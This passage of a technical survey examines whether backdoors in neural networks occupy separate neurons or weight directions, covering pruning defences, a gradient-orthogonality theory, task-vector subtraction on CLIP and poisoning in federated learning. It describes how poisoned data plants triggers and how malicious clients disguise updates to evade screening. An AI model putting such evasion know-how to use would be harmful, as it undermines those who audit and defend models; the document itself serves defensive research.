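Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, MNP brought the average ASR down to 4%, and clean accuracy fell by about 0.7 percentage points on average. The worst result was an ASR of 20%, against an attack on the network's internal features. Like RNP, MNP was less effective when the attacker poisoned few images. With 5,000 poisoned images, it cut the ASR of BadNets to 0.47% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points, but with 250 it left the ASR at 10% and lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points.

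### When pruning fails

Fine-pruning has done much worse in some later tests. When Lin and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 networks, the ASR fell only from 95.03% to 57.13% for BadNets and from 99.92% to 99.26% for Blended. Clean accuracy barely changed in either case. Other pruning methods have removed Blended backdoors from similar networks, so fine-pruning's failure does not necessarily mean that the Blended backdoor has no separate neurons to delete.

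| Method | Clue | Fine-tuning afterwards | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | quiet on clean images | yes | 93.47 → 93.17 | 99.92 → 99.26 | Lin and colleagues |
| ANP | fragile when perturbed | no | 94.82 → 93.44 | 100.00 → 0.46 | Wu and Wang |
| CLP | high Lipschitz bound | no | 92.15 → 90.61 | 99.99 → 1.67 | Li, Jiang and Yi |
| Pre-activation (clean data only) | mismatched stored statistics | no | 94.17 → 94.17 | 99.62 → 2.71 | Zheng and colleagues |
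| MNP | large for its contribution | no | 92.15 → 91.79 | 99.99 → 0.87 | Li, Jiang and Yi |

Each row is a Blended attack on CIFAR-10, but the networks and settings differ between papers, so small differences between rows mean little. Zheng and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they also ran fine-pruning in their pre-activation experiments. Against Blended, fine-pruning left the ASR at 90.92% and cut clean accuracy from 94.17% to 70.92%. Their own method deleted different neurons and lost no measurable accuracy, so fine-pruning's result does not show severe overlap between backdoor and main-task neurons. The accuracy loss and the surviving backdoor came from fine-pruning's choice of neurons or from the fine-tuning that followed, which Lin and colleagues warn can bring a backdoor back.

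Results also depend heavily on the details of the test. In *CL-Guard*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) retested several of these defences on the architecture that Lin and colleagues used. This time fine-pruning worked against Blended, cutting the ASR from 98.23% to 5.61%, whereas ANP left it at 95.78%, nearly the reverse of the results in the table. Xiao and colleagues gave the defender 10% of the training data, compared with 5% in Lin and colleagues' tests and 1% in Wu and Wang's, though this alone may not explain the reversal. Results can also depend on how the attacker's network was trained.

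One successful deletion is therefore enough to prove that a network contains a deletable set, but a failed deletion shows only that one method, run in one way, didn't find one.

### What a successful deletion shows

If deleting a set of neurons makes the ASR collapse while clean accuracy holds, the set must have contained something the backdoor needed, and the network can perform the main task without those neurons. This is all a defender wants, but it doesn't show that the deleted neurons served only the backdoor.

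Some of the 233 deleted neurons may not have served the backdoor. Wu and Wang suspect that ANP also deletes sensitive neurons unrelated to the trigger, because benign networks contain sensitive neurons too. To learn which deletions mattered, an experimenter would have to restore the neurons and measure the attack success rate.

Nor does the result rule out that the deleted neurons did main-task work. Take the ordinary feature $p$ (0 or 2) and the trigger signal $t$ (0 or 1) from the earlier classifier, and let two neurons compute

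$$h_1 = p, \qquad h_2 = p + 2t, \qquad s = h_1 + h_2 - 1,$$

with a positive score $s$ again giving the target class. Clean inputs score $-1$ when $p = 0$ and $3$ when $p = 2$, and an input with $p = 0$ and the trigger scores $1$. After a defender deletes $h_2$, the scores are $-1$, $1$ and $-1$. Every clean input still gets the right answer, and the backdoor is gone. But $h_2$ had been supplying half of the main-task signal. The main task used $h_2$ without needing it, because $h_1$ carried the same information.

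Clean accuracy can't detect this kind of overlap because it changes only when the network's answers change. The loss rises even when the answer stays the same, because the score for $p = 2$ has dropped from 3 to 1 and the network is less confident. Li, Jiang and Yi could therefore use the loss to find "hybrid" filters. MNP is meant to delete the hybrid filters that matter most to the backdoor, along with the purely backdoor ones. If it does, some of the most successful reported deletions include filters that served both tasks.

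Zheng and colleagues' definition of a backdoor neuron doesn't help here either. They call a neuron a backdoor neuron if deleting it makes the network better at classifying triggered images correctly. The definition doesn't mention clean images, so it would also cover a neuron that the main task relied on.

Finally, the backdoor may also depend on neurons that the defender left in place. An experimenter can test for this by deleting the main-task neurons instead, but the resulting ASR can be misleading, because a network so damaged that it assigns every input to the target class has an ASR of 100%.

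### Accuracy that fine-tuning restores

Fine-tuning after pruning makes it even harder to infer separation from a successful defence. If the defender prunes neurons that the main task needed, accuracy falls, but fine-tuning can restore it by adjusting the remaining weights. The final accuracy can then be high even though the main task relied on the pruned neurons.

Liu and colleagues built a backdoored speech recogniser to make the main and backdoor tasks overlap. They trained a clean network, deleted its dormant neurons and retrained the rest on poisoned data. They then put the deleted neurons back as decoys, with lowered biases to keep them inactive. Both tasks ended up using about 15% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. Liu and colleagues note that shared neurons can still signal the trigger by how strongly they fire.

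As described earlier, pruning alone reduced clean accuracy far more in this network than in the ordinary backdoored one. After fine-pruning, that difference disappeared, with the ordinary network at 98.8% clean accuracy and a 2% ASR, and the network built to overlap at 98.6% and 0%. Only the accuracy measured after pruning and before fine-tuning shows which network had kept its tasks separate, so a defence's final scores alone provide little evidence for set separation.

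CL-Guard, a recent defence, still assumes that backdoor and main-task neurons are separate. Xiao and colleagues argue that backdoors typically exploit neurons that contribute little to the main task, so they try to identify the critical neurons and suppress the rest. Using clean images, they score each neuron's contribution to the network's output and grade it as important, secondary or unimportant, first for single images, then for classes and then for the whole network. The important neurons make up roughly 30% of the total. To bring the critical set up to 60%, the method tries random samples of secondary neurons and keeps the one that best preserves accuracy.

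CL-Guard then trains the network on clean data with the non-critical neurons masked. Finally, it trains this sparse network together with the full one, and each learns partly from the other's outputs. On CIFAR-10, CL-Guard reduced the ASR of eleven attacks to below 8%, while average clean accuracy stayed at about 92.5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the ASR of nine attacks fell below 7%, but clean accuracy dropped by 4 to 6 points.

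CL-Guard is an impressive defence, but its results don't cleanly test the partition. The training stages can also change the critical neurons' weights, and Xiao and colleagues accept that some backdoor neurons may remain in the critical set. Replacing the critical set with randomly chosen neurons did worse overall, but they concede that it may still help the network forget the backdoor, and that the main difficulty is then recovering accuracy. If training around a random set of neurons can weaken a backdoor, CL-Guard's low ASR doesn't show that its critical set was free of backdoor neurons.

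## Separate directions instead of separate weights

Pruning can expose a backdoor that has some neurons of its own, but it is a poor test for a backdoor spread over neurons the main task needs. Such a backdoor may still be removable if the two tasks correspond to different directions in weight space, as in the two-weight classifier above. Zhang and colleagues developed a theory of why the tasks should separate this way, and Abdelraheem and colleagues estimated a backdoor's direction in real networks and subtracted it.

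### A backdoor learned before the main task

The theory starts from how quickly networks learn backdoors. In the CIFAR-10 run described earlier, the trigger worked almost perfectly after ten epochs (passes through the data), when clean accuracy was still 71%. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat poisoned training as two stages, in which the network first learns the backdoor task and then the main task. Models that learn tasks one after another often forget the earlier ones, so the theory has to explain why the network keeps the backdoor.

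In ordinary poisoned training, the backdoor's persistence is unsurprising because the poisoned images stay in the training set and keep reinforcing it. But Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 in two separate stages, first on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on only clean images for 100 more. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the ASR stayed at 100%.

Let $\theta_1$ be the weights after the backdoor stage and $\theta_2$ the weights after the main-task stage. For a triggered input $\tilde x$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(\tilde x;\theta_1)$ is the direction in weight space that changes the network's output on $\tilde x$ fastest. The orthogonality condition is that this direction is perpendicular to the whole movement of the weights during the second stage:

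$$\nabla_\theta f(\tilde x;\theta_1)\cdot(\theta_2-\theta_1)=0 \quad\text{for every triggered training input } \tilde x.$$

Under this condition, their theorem states that $f(\tilde x;\theta_2)=f(\tilde x;\theta_1)$, so main-task training leaves the backdoor exactly as it was. The proof replaces the network with its linear approximation around $\theta_1$, a common simplification for very large networks:

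$$f(\tilde x;\theta_2)=f(\tilde x;\theta_1)+\nabla_\theta f(\tilde x;\theta_1)\cdot(\theta_2-\theta_1).$$

The last term is zero by assumption, which completes the proof.

In the linearised model, the output on $\tilde x$ stays the same exactly when the dot product is zero, so the theorem's conclusion just restates its condition. The theorem can't explain why backdoors survive main-task training until someone shows that this training meets the condition.

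Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound for the case where it holds only roughly. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the average squared error on triggered inputs after each stage. Then

$$r_2 \le 2r_1 + \frac{2}{n_b}\,\big\|(\Phi_c^\top\Phi_c)^{-1}\big\|^2\,\|\tilde Y_c\|^2\,\big\|\Phi_c^\top\Phi_b\big\|_F^2,$$

where the columns of $\Phi_c$ and $\Phi_b$ are the output gradients of the clean and the triggered examples, $n_b$ is the number of triggered examples, and $\tilde Y_c$ is the error that remains on clean examples after the first stage. The last factor adds up the squared dot products between every clean gradient and every triggered one. If they are all small, and the other factors aren't too large, the backdoor survives.

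The derivation assumes that $\Phi_c$ is an invertible square matrix, which would require as many clean examples as weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. When a model has more weights than examples, the usual choice is the solution that changes the weights least, and it gives the same bound. The inverse matrix is a more serious problem because its norm is huge when some clean gradients nearly duplicate others. The bound can then be too loose to guarantee anything, even if the clean and triggered gradients are almost perpendicular.

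### What an angle of 79 degrees means

Zhang and colleagues measured orthogonality by averaging the loss gradient over a batch of 1,024 clean images and over a batch of 1,024 triggered ones, then computing the angle between the two averages. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the angle was 72.37 degrees after 10 epochs and 78.79 degrees after 100.

The measured angle compares two average loss gradients at a single point in training, whereas the theorem concerns the network's output on each triggered example and the total movement of the weights. Even when the average gradients are perpendicular, a step along the backdoor gradient can change the loss on individual clean examples. Suppose that the backdoor gradient is $(1,0)$ and that two clean examples have gradients $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The average clean gradient is $(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to the backdoor gradient, but a step along $(1,0)$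 raises the loss on the first clean example and lowers it on the second.

Zhang and colleagues take their 70-degree threshold for orthogonality, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.34, from an earlier study of forgetting in wide networks. For BadNets, the cosine between the two gradients is about 0.30 early in training and 0.19 at the end. Two random directions in a space of 11 million dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.0003, so the gradients are strongly aligned compared with random directions.

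At a cosine of 0.19, a small gradient step on the clean loss also lowers the backdoor loss, by 19% as much as a gradient step of the same length on the backdoor loss would. So clean training slightly reinforces the backdoor at that point. This would help to explain why the backdoor survives, but the theorem gives a different explanation.

Random directions may be too strict a standard, because gradients from one network share structure whatever the task. A network without a backdoor is a better comparison. Zhang and colleagues report an angle of 31.07 degrees for one after 10 epochs and 42.27 after 100, though they don't explain what they used in place of the poisoned images. The angle for BadNets is clearly larger, so the average gradients of the two tasks seem unusually far apart, though they are not orthogonal.

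A defender doesn't need the backdoor and clean gradients to be perpendicular. She can remove the component of the backdoor gradient that lies along the clean gradient and step in the direction that remains. To first order, this step leaves the average clean loss unchanged. It raises the backdoor loss 98% as fast as the unrestricted step when the gradients are 79 degrees apart, and 68% as fast when they are 43 degrees apart. Protecting every clean example, and not only their average, is harder, and a single angle can't show whether a step does that.

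The angle also depends on the network. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ReLU, the network's non-linear function, with the smoother Softplus, the final angle for BadNets fell from 79 to 47 degrees, while the ASR stayed at 100%. Among small convolutional networks, the angle rose from 60 degrees with four convolutional layers to 76 with eight. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 50% hardly changed the angle.

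### Do low angles predict failed defences?

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 attacks against 12 defences, and every defence failed against at least one attack. They argue that pruning and unlearning defences work well when the tasks are orthogonal and poorly when they are not. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 after each of four such defences was applied. NAD stands for Neural Attention Distillation, and SEAM is an unlearning defence.

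| Attack | Trigger | Final angle (degrees) | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | fixed patch | 78.8 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Lira | learned, nearly invisible noise | 72.8 | 60.4% | 100.0% | 21.7% | 2.0% |
| SIG | faint stripes | 72.2 | 79.1% | 96.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| WaNet | slight warp | 65.4 | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Instagram | photo filter | 62.4 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
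| Reflection | blended reflection | 61.0 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 94.3% | 27.0% |
| Composite | combination of ordinary features | 43.0 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 52.4% |

The attacks with the smallest and largest angles support the argument. The Composite attack has by far the smallest angle, about the same as the clean network's, and none of the four defences removed it. BadNets has the largest angle, and all four removed it. The attacks in between do not follow this pattern. Lira and SIG have angles above 70 degrees but survived fine-pruning and NAD, while all four defences removed WaNet and Instagram, whose angles are below 70 degrees.

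Across the 13 attacks with a reported angle, the rank correlation between the angle and the remaining ASR is about −0.2 for fine-pruning and ANP, and −0.3 for NAD. It is about −0.8 for SEAM, but SEAM cut the ASR below 4% for 11 of the 13 attacks, so the ranking of attacks depends mostly on small differences in ASR.

Orthogonality is also partly confounded with linearity, which Zhang and colleagues measured by how well a straight-line fit predicts changes in the suspected backdoor neurons' outputs from changes in their inputs. Most attacks with small angles also had low linearity scores. SIG had a large angle but a low linearity score, so its resistance could have more to do with linearity than with orthogonality.

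Changing one attack at a time gives better evidence. In one variant, the trigger worked only on images from a chosen class, so the network had to recognise both the class and the trigger. This reduced the angle to 47–53 degrees for all three triggers tested. When the patch made the network classify cats as frogs, fine-pruning left an ASR of 50%, compared with about 1% for an ordinary patch. When it made the network classify horses as lorries, the angle was even smaller, but fine-pruning left an ASR of only 9%. In another variant, the attacker kept the poisoned network's activations close to those of a clean one. With a warp as the trigger, the angle dropped to 56 degrees, yet fine-pruning and NAD each cut the ASR to about 4%.

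The proposed link between small angles and failed defences doesn't follow from the theorem either. In the theory, orthogonality protects a backdoor from clean training, so Zhang and colleagues expect less orthogonal backdoors to fade in the second stage. But fine-pruning and NAD both involve clean training, and less orthogonal backdoors are supposed to resist them better. The sign of the alignment, which is lost when the bound squares it, could reconcile these claims. If the clean and backdoor loss gradients point partly the same way, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

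Their argument about pruning also assumes that orthogonal gradients make backdoor neurons easier to separate from benign ones. But orthogonal directions can use all the same neurons, in which case pruning would fail however large the angle between them was. Lira and SIG might be examples. However, ANP removed most of the SIG backdoor by pruning, so that backdoor must have relied on some neurons that the main task could do without.

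### A case where independence can be proved

For linear models, there is a proof that the two tasks can be fully independent. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, consider an attacker who adds a single example to the training set. The classifier scores an input $x$ as $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is its weights, and training minimises

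$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\;1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i),$$

where each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1 and $C$ sets how much errors count relative to large weights.

The attacker looks for a direction that clean data never uses, meaning a unit vector $u$ with $u\cdot x=0$ for every clean input. A pixel that is always black would provide one. The poisoned example is $x_p = ru$, with label 1 and length $r$. Now write the weights as $w = au + v$, with $v$ perpendicular to $u$. Clean inputs get the score $v\cdot x$, the poisoned example gets $ar$, and $\|w\|^2 = a^2 + \|v\|^2$. So the loss becomes

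$$\Big[\tfrac12\|v\|^2 + C\sum_{\text{clean}}\max(0,\,1-y_i\,v\cdot x_i)\Big] + \Big[\tfrac12a^2 + C\max(0,\,1-ar)\Big].$$

The brackets have no variable in common, so training solves two separate problems. The first is the same as training on clean data alone, and the poisoned classifier therefore gives every clean input the same score as a classifier trained without the poisoned example. In the second, the minimum is at $a=1/r$ when $r$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{C}$, which gives the poisoned example a score of 1. Adding a large enough multiple of $x_p$ to any input then pushes it into the target class.

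Peinemann and colleagues checked the result by adding a feature to their datasets that was zero for every clean example. On 100 test inputs, the clean and poisoned models' predictions agreed to two decimal places.

In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input itself, so the requirement $u\cdot x=0$ makes the unused direction $u$ exactly orthogonal to the gradient for each clean example. The proof therefore guarantees separate directions, but it guarantees separate weights only when $u$ lies along a coordinate axis. This is the case when $u$ corresponds to a single unused pixel, whose weight serves only the backdoor. But suppose that two pixels vary from image to image and always equal each other. The unused direction is then their difference, so the backdoor raises one pixel's weight and lowers the other's by the same amount, and the main task may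 be using both weights.

The split fails as soon as clean data varies along $u$. For that case, Peinemann and colleagues prove the weaker result that, on clean data, the poisoned model's expected discrepancy from the best possible predictor is at most $n/(n-1)$ times its discrepancy on the poisoned distribution, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For ReLU networks, they prove that one sufficiently large poisoned example can plant a backdoor if the layers are wide enough, and the same bound limits the harm to the main task. They don't prove that poisoning leaves the main-task part of the network unchanged.

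### Subtracting the backdoor

Without such a proof, a researcher can look for the backdoor's direction by experiment. Abdelraheem and colleagues did this for CLIP, a model pre-trained on captioned images, which classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. Their method, TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor Arithmetic), builds on task vectors. A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. If fine-tuning on task $k$ changes the pre-trained weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ to $\theta_k$, the task vector is $\tau_k=\theta_k-\theta_{\text{pre}}$. Adding a multiple of $\tau_k$ to the weights makes the model better at task $k$, and subtracting one makes it worse.

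For this to remove a backdoor cleanly, the main-task vector $\tau_c$ and the trigger vector $\tau_t$ mustn't interfere with each other. The property is known as weight disentanglement:

$$f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_c\tau_c+\alpha_t\tau_t)=\begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_c\tau_c) & \text{if } x \text{ is clean,}\\ f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ carries the trigger.}\end{cases}$$

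The network gives the same outputs on clean images as it would without the trigger vector, and the same outputs on triggered images as it would without the main-task vector. This property is defined by the outputs, not by the angle between the two vectors. Even perpendicular vectors can interfere with each other in a non-linear network.

To measure how far a network departs from the equation, Abdelraheem and colleagues used the disentanglement error,

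$$\xi(\alpha_c,\alpha_t)=\sum_{i\in\{c,t\}}\Pr_{x\sim\mu_i}\Big[f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_i\tau_i)\neq f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_c\tau_c+\alpha_t\tau_t)\Big],$$

where $\mu_c$ is the distribution of clean images, $\mu_t$ that of triggered ones, and $f$ stands for the predicted class. It is zero if the combined network always agrees with the relevant single-vector network.

A defender has the backdoored weights $\theta_{\text{bd}}$ but doesn't know either vector. As outlined earlier, the defender trains the network further on triggered images to get the weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, which give the estimate $\hat\tau_t=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{bd}}$. The repaired weights are $\theta_{\text{bd}}-\alpha\hat\tau_t$, and the defender chooses $\alpha$ by trying a range of values on a small validation set.

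In the main experiments, Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on three datasets with 3% of the training images poisoned, then estimated the trigger vector from 2,000 triggered images. The results are averages over four runs. The last column compares the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor with the accuracy gained by fine-tuning the pre-trained model.

| Dataset | Trigger | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Share of fine-tuning gain lost |
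|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | BadNets | 91.40 → 1.25 | 74.43 → 70.68 | 29% |
| SUN397 | Blended | 99.92 → 0.00 | 74.72 → 73.36 | 10% |
| SUN397 | WaNet | 99.62 → 0.00 | 74.71 → 73.31 | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 99.96 → 0.02 | 88.77 → 85.61 | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 99.98 → 0.18 | 88.71 → 85.17 | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 99.72 → 0.04 | 88.66 → 87.61 | 4% |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 93.56 → 1.96 | 67.23 → 63.85 | 44% |
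| ImageNet | Blended | 99.91 → 0.00 | 67.50 → 66.06 | 18% |
| ImageNet | WaNet | 99.86 → 0.00 | 67.64 → 65.77 | 23% |

A single subtraction removes nearly all of each backdoor, which is strong evidence for directional separation. Clean accuracy falls by 2.3 percentage points on average, and the network keeps at least 95% of its clean accuracy in almost every case. But CLIP could already classify about 60% of these images before fine-tuning, and $\tau_c$ represents only what fine-tuning added. As a share of that gain, the loss is between 4% and 44%. The two vectors are largely disentangled for WaNet on CIFAR-100 and much less so for BadNets on ImageNet.

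As with *Neural Attention Distillation*, the method's success doesn't show whether the backdoor also has its own weights, because the method can change every weight in the image encoder. Finding out would require pruning the same networks.

The defender also had more triggered images than the attacker, who poisoned about 480 images for SUN397 and 1,350 for ImageNet at a 3% poisoning rate. The defender may not need so many, since larger sets brought no clear improvement in a separate experiment.

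### A main-task vector defined as the remainder

Abdelraheem and colleagues tested disentanglement directly by plotting $\xi$ over a range of $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_t$, and found large regions where it was low. Their main-task vector, however, isn't an independent measurement. They scaled the trigger vector by $\alpha^*$, the value that brings the ASR to zero, and defined the main-task vector as whatever was left of the total change:

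$$\hat\tau_c=(\theta_{\text{bd}}-\theta_{\text{pre}})-\alpha^*\hat\tau_t.$$

By construction, adding both vectors to the original CLIP model gives the backdoored network. At the point in the plot where both are at full strength, the clean half of $\xi$ compares the backdoored network with $\theta_{\text{pre}}+\hat\tau_c$, which equals $\theta_{\text{bd}}-\alpha^*\hat\tau_t$, the network after TBAR. This half therefore checks again that the subtraction hardly changed the answers on clean images. The triggered half is more informative because it tests whether adding the trigger vector to the original CLIP model, which never had a backdoor, makes it respond to the trigger as the backdoored network does. Low error there is good evidence that the trigger vector carries the backdoor by itself. A stronger test of the clean half would use the task vector of a separate network trained only on clean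 data.

The equation also implies that, once the trigger vector is removed, a triggered image should get the answer the original CLIP model would give. ASR doesn't measure whether it does, even when it is low.

Abdelraheem and colleagues also took trigger vectors from a backdoored ImageNet model and subtracted them from models trained on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, with the same trigger and target label, the ASR fell from over 99% to below 1% for all three triggers. On SUN397, with the same trigger but a different target label ("river" instead of "orange"), the ASR still fell to between 1% and 5%. The vector therefore seems to contain part of the model's general response to the trigger, not just a link between the trigger and one label.

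But a direction that barely affects one main task can badly damage another. On SUN397, the Blended vector reduced clean accuracy from 74.81% to 62.91%, erasing 89% of the gain from fine-tuning the original CLIP model, which scored 61.46%. A vector estimated on SUN397 itself removed the same kind of backdoor while erasing 10% of that gain.

### When the defender doesn't have the trigger

Abdelraheem and colleagues also planted backdoors in whole CLIP models using 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of them poisoned to make triggered images match captions about bananas. Given the true trigger, TBAR reduced the ASR of BadNets in the smaller of two models from 84.48% to 0.38%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 61.69% to 59.28%. CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes on 100,000 clean images and doesn't need the trigger, reduced the ASR to 4.11% and accuracy to 51.41%.

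Poison unlearning worked about as well as TBAR when stopped after an epoch or two. Running it longer often caused sharp drops in clean accuracy. TBAR was more stable, probably because it fixes a direction first and then tunes only how far to move along it.

Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstructed a substitute trigger with DECREE, an existing method that searches for a small patch that makes CLIP represent all images alike. They stamped the patch on clean images, used the class that the backdoored model then predicted as the target label, and ran TBAR on the stamped images with that label. The true trigger's ASR kept falling after the substitute trigger had stopped working, so they increased $\alpha$ for about ten more steps, as long as clean accuracy stayed above a set threshold.

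In the smaller model, with a floor of 90% of the original accuracy, this brought the ASR below 1% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. The WaNet result is surprising because its trigger is a warp and doesn't resemble a patch. For two of the three attacks, accuracy fell more than it did with the true trigger. For Blended, it fell from 61.39% to 55.56%, compared with 60.46% with the true trigger. In the larger model, with a floor of 98%, the ASR was 1.20% for Blended and zero for WaNet, but 15.28% for BadNets.

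This approach fails against BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its patch specifically for CLIP, because DECREE doesn't detect the backdoor. A defender who relies on DECREE therefore has no vector to subtract. Given the true trigger, though, TBAR cut BadCLIP's attack success rate in the larger model from 99.97% to 0.14% and lowered accuracy by about two points.

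## Coupled weights in federated learning

In the experiments described so far, one party trained the network on one pool of data. Federated learning divides the training among many clients, which makes backdoor weights much harder to identify. Huang and colleagues called this difficulty the poison-coupling effect. Xu and colleagues later used "coupled" for a stronger claim, that backdoor weights also contribute to the main task, but there is much less evidence for it.

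### How a client plants a backdoor in a shared model

Suppose that forty hospitals want a joint image classifier but can't pool their patients' images. A server sends each hospital (a client) the current global model. Each client trains it briefly on its own images and returns the change in the weights. If client $i$ returns $\Delta_i^t$ in round $t$, the server sets the new global weights to

$$\theta^t = \theta^{t-1} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i^t,$$

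where $n$ is the number of clients. This procedure is federated averaging. The server never sees the images, so a malicious client can poison its own data without anyone noticing.

*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) describes the attacker's aim as making the backdoor as reliable as possible while keeping the loss of main-task accuracy below a chosen threshold. The malicious client therefore leaves part of its data clean and minimises the sum of a main-task loss and a backdoor loss, as in ordinary poisoning. If it trained on triggered images alone, its updates would push the global model towards giving every input the target label, and clean accuracy would suffer.

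Training on both tasks also helps hide the malicious client. Suppose a typical honest update is $(1, 0)$ and a malicious client returns $(1, 0.5)$, where the second number is the backdoor component. Their cosine similarity is 0.89. Honest clients with different kinds of data could easily return updates 40 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of only 0.77. A server that screens for unusual updates would flag an honest client first.

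*Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports a similar pattern in trained models. It compares the last dense layer of each client's model with the same layer of the previous global model. As the clients' data became more varied, honest clients' layers became less similar to the global layer, and could become less similar to it than the backdoored clients' layers were.

But updates can be similar even when the tasks use separate weights. In the two-number example, the backdoor component changes a weight that the honest update doesn't change, yet the two updates are hard to tell apart.

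### Pruning a federated model

Huang and colleagues examined finished models rather than updates. They applied CLP, which prunes channels with unusually high Lipschitz bounds, to two ResNet-9 classifiers for CIFAR-10. Both had a BadNets backdoor, but one was trained centrally and the other by federated averaging. In the federated model, even heavy pruning lowered the ASR only to about 30%, and by then clean accuracy had dropped by about 35 percentage points. CLP worked much better on the centrally trained model, whose channels had more varied Lipschitz values. The federated model's values fell within the narrow band described earlier, which left little basis for ranking its channels.

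The case study shows only statistical coupling. The 35-point loss could come from functional overlap, where the backdoor channels are also main-task channels, but a poor ranking would produce it too. In a layer of 500 channels where 20 serve only the backdoor, a defender whose ranking is no better than random would have to delete about 350 channels to remove 14 of the 20. That would badly damage the main task even though the two tasks share no channels.

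Huang and colleagues compared only one model of each kind, so federated training may not fully explain why the federated model resisted pruning. In their main experiments, 4 of 40 clients poison half of their data, so only 5% of all images carry the trigger. If the case study's federated model had the same share of poisoned data, this may account for some of its resistance, since RNP and MNP also did worse on lightly poisoned networks.

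Weights that look alike on one measure may also differ on another. According to *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, benign and triggered data give distinct patterns of parameter importance, even when honest clients' data vary. Its measure is Fisher information, which for a single weight $\theta_j$ is usually estimated as

$$F_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right],$$

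where $p(y\mid x;\theta)$ is the probability the network gives to label $y$. *Fisher Calibration for Backdoor-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning* explains the idea in terms of noise: disturbing an informative parameter raises the loss more than disturbing an uninformative one by the same amount.

A norm depends only on the weights, but Fisher information also depends on the data. Two channels with equal norms can therefore differ greatly in their importance to the backdoor. A defender who has only the finished model can't measure that importance, because doing so requires triggered images.

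A researcher with triggered images could use Fisher information to test for functional overlap. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020) comes close to such a test. It presents RLR, a defence that reverses a weight's update when too few clients agree on its direction. To see how RLR affected the influence of honest and corrupt clients, the paper uses triggered images to identify the 100 weights most important for predicting the target label and the 100 most important for predicting the true label.

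Counting the weights that appear on both lists would show how much the two answers depend on the same weights. Two random lists of 100 weights would almost never overlap in a network the size of the ResNet-9, which has 6.57 million. But some weights may matter to almost any task, so the count would also need to be compared with the count for two harmless tasks.

### From similar weights to shared weights

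Xu and colleagues initially use "poison-coupling effect" to mean that malicious clients' updates resemble honest clients' updates. When they criticise pruning defences, they also claim that backdoor parameters are often coupled with benign ones, "meaning they also contribute to the main task". This functional overlap doesn't follow from the resemblance between updates.

They offer little direct evidence that backdoor and main-task weights are coupled. They allow the two sets of weights to overlap but don't measure the overlap. In their unlearning experiment with six clients, two of them malicious, the server made each client's model forget the main task, and the malicious models' loss rose much more than the benign models' loss. They attribute this to backdoor parameters being less active on clean inputs, an explanation that, if anything, counts against shared weights.

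### Giving each client its own weights

Huang and colleagues propose Lockdown, a defence that tries to prevent statistical coupling during training. Each client may train only a quarter of the weights, and it gradually adjusts which quarter to suit its own data. At the end, the server deletes the weights that too few clients kept. Huang and colleagues reason that honest clients don't need weights that only recognise the trigger, and that few clients should therefore keep them.

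Client $i$ has a mask $m_i$ with a 1 for every weight it may train and a 0 for every other weight. By default, all clients start with the same random mask. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The server sends each client the global weights inside its mask.
2. The client computes the gradient of its own loss and adds to its mask a few weights with the largest gradients. (It skips this step in the first round.)
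3. The client trains on its own data, changing only the weights inside its mask.
4. The client drops from its mask about as many weights as it added, choosing those with the smallest magnitudes.
5. The client returns its mask and its trained weights $w_i$, and the server updates the global weights $w$ to

$$w - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} m_i\odot(w-w_i),$$

where $M$ is the number of clients and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

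After 200 rounds, the server takes a vote, which Huang and colleagues call consensus fusion. For each weight $j$ it computes

$$c_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sum_{i=1}^{M}[m_i]_j\ge q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the final model is $c\odot w$. With 40 clients, the default threshold $q$ is 20. A weight that only the four attackers kept gets four votes, so the server sets it to zero.

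The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when 4 of the 40 clients are malicious and poison half of their images with a BadNets trigger. Data are IID when every client gets an even random share, and non-IID when the mix of classes differs between clients. The last column gives the share of triggered images that the model still classifies correctly.

| Data | Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Triggered images classified correctly (%) |
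|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | none | 91.0 | 66.1 | 32.9 |
| IID | RLR | 86.3 | 4.3 | 81.7 |
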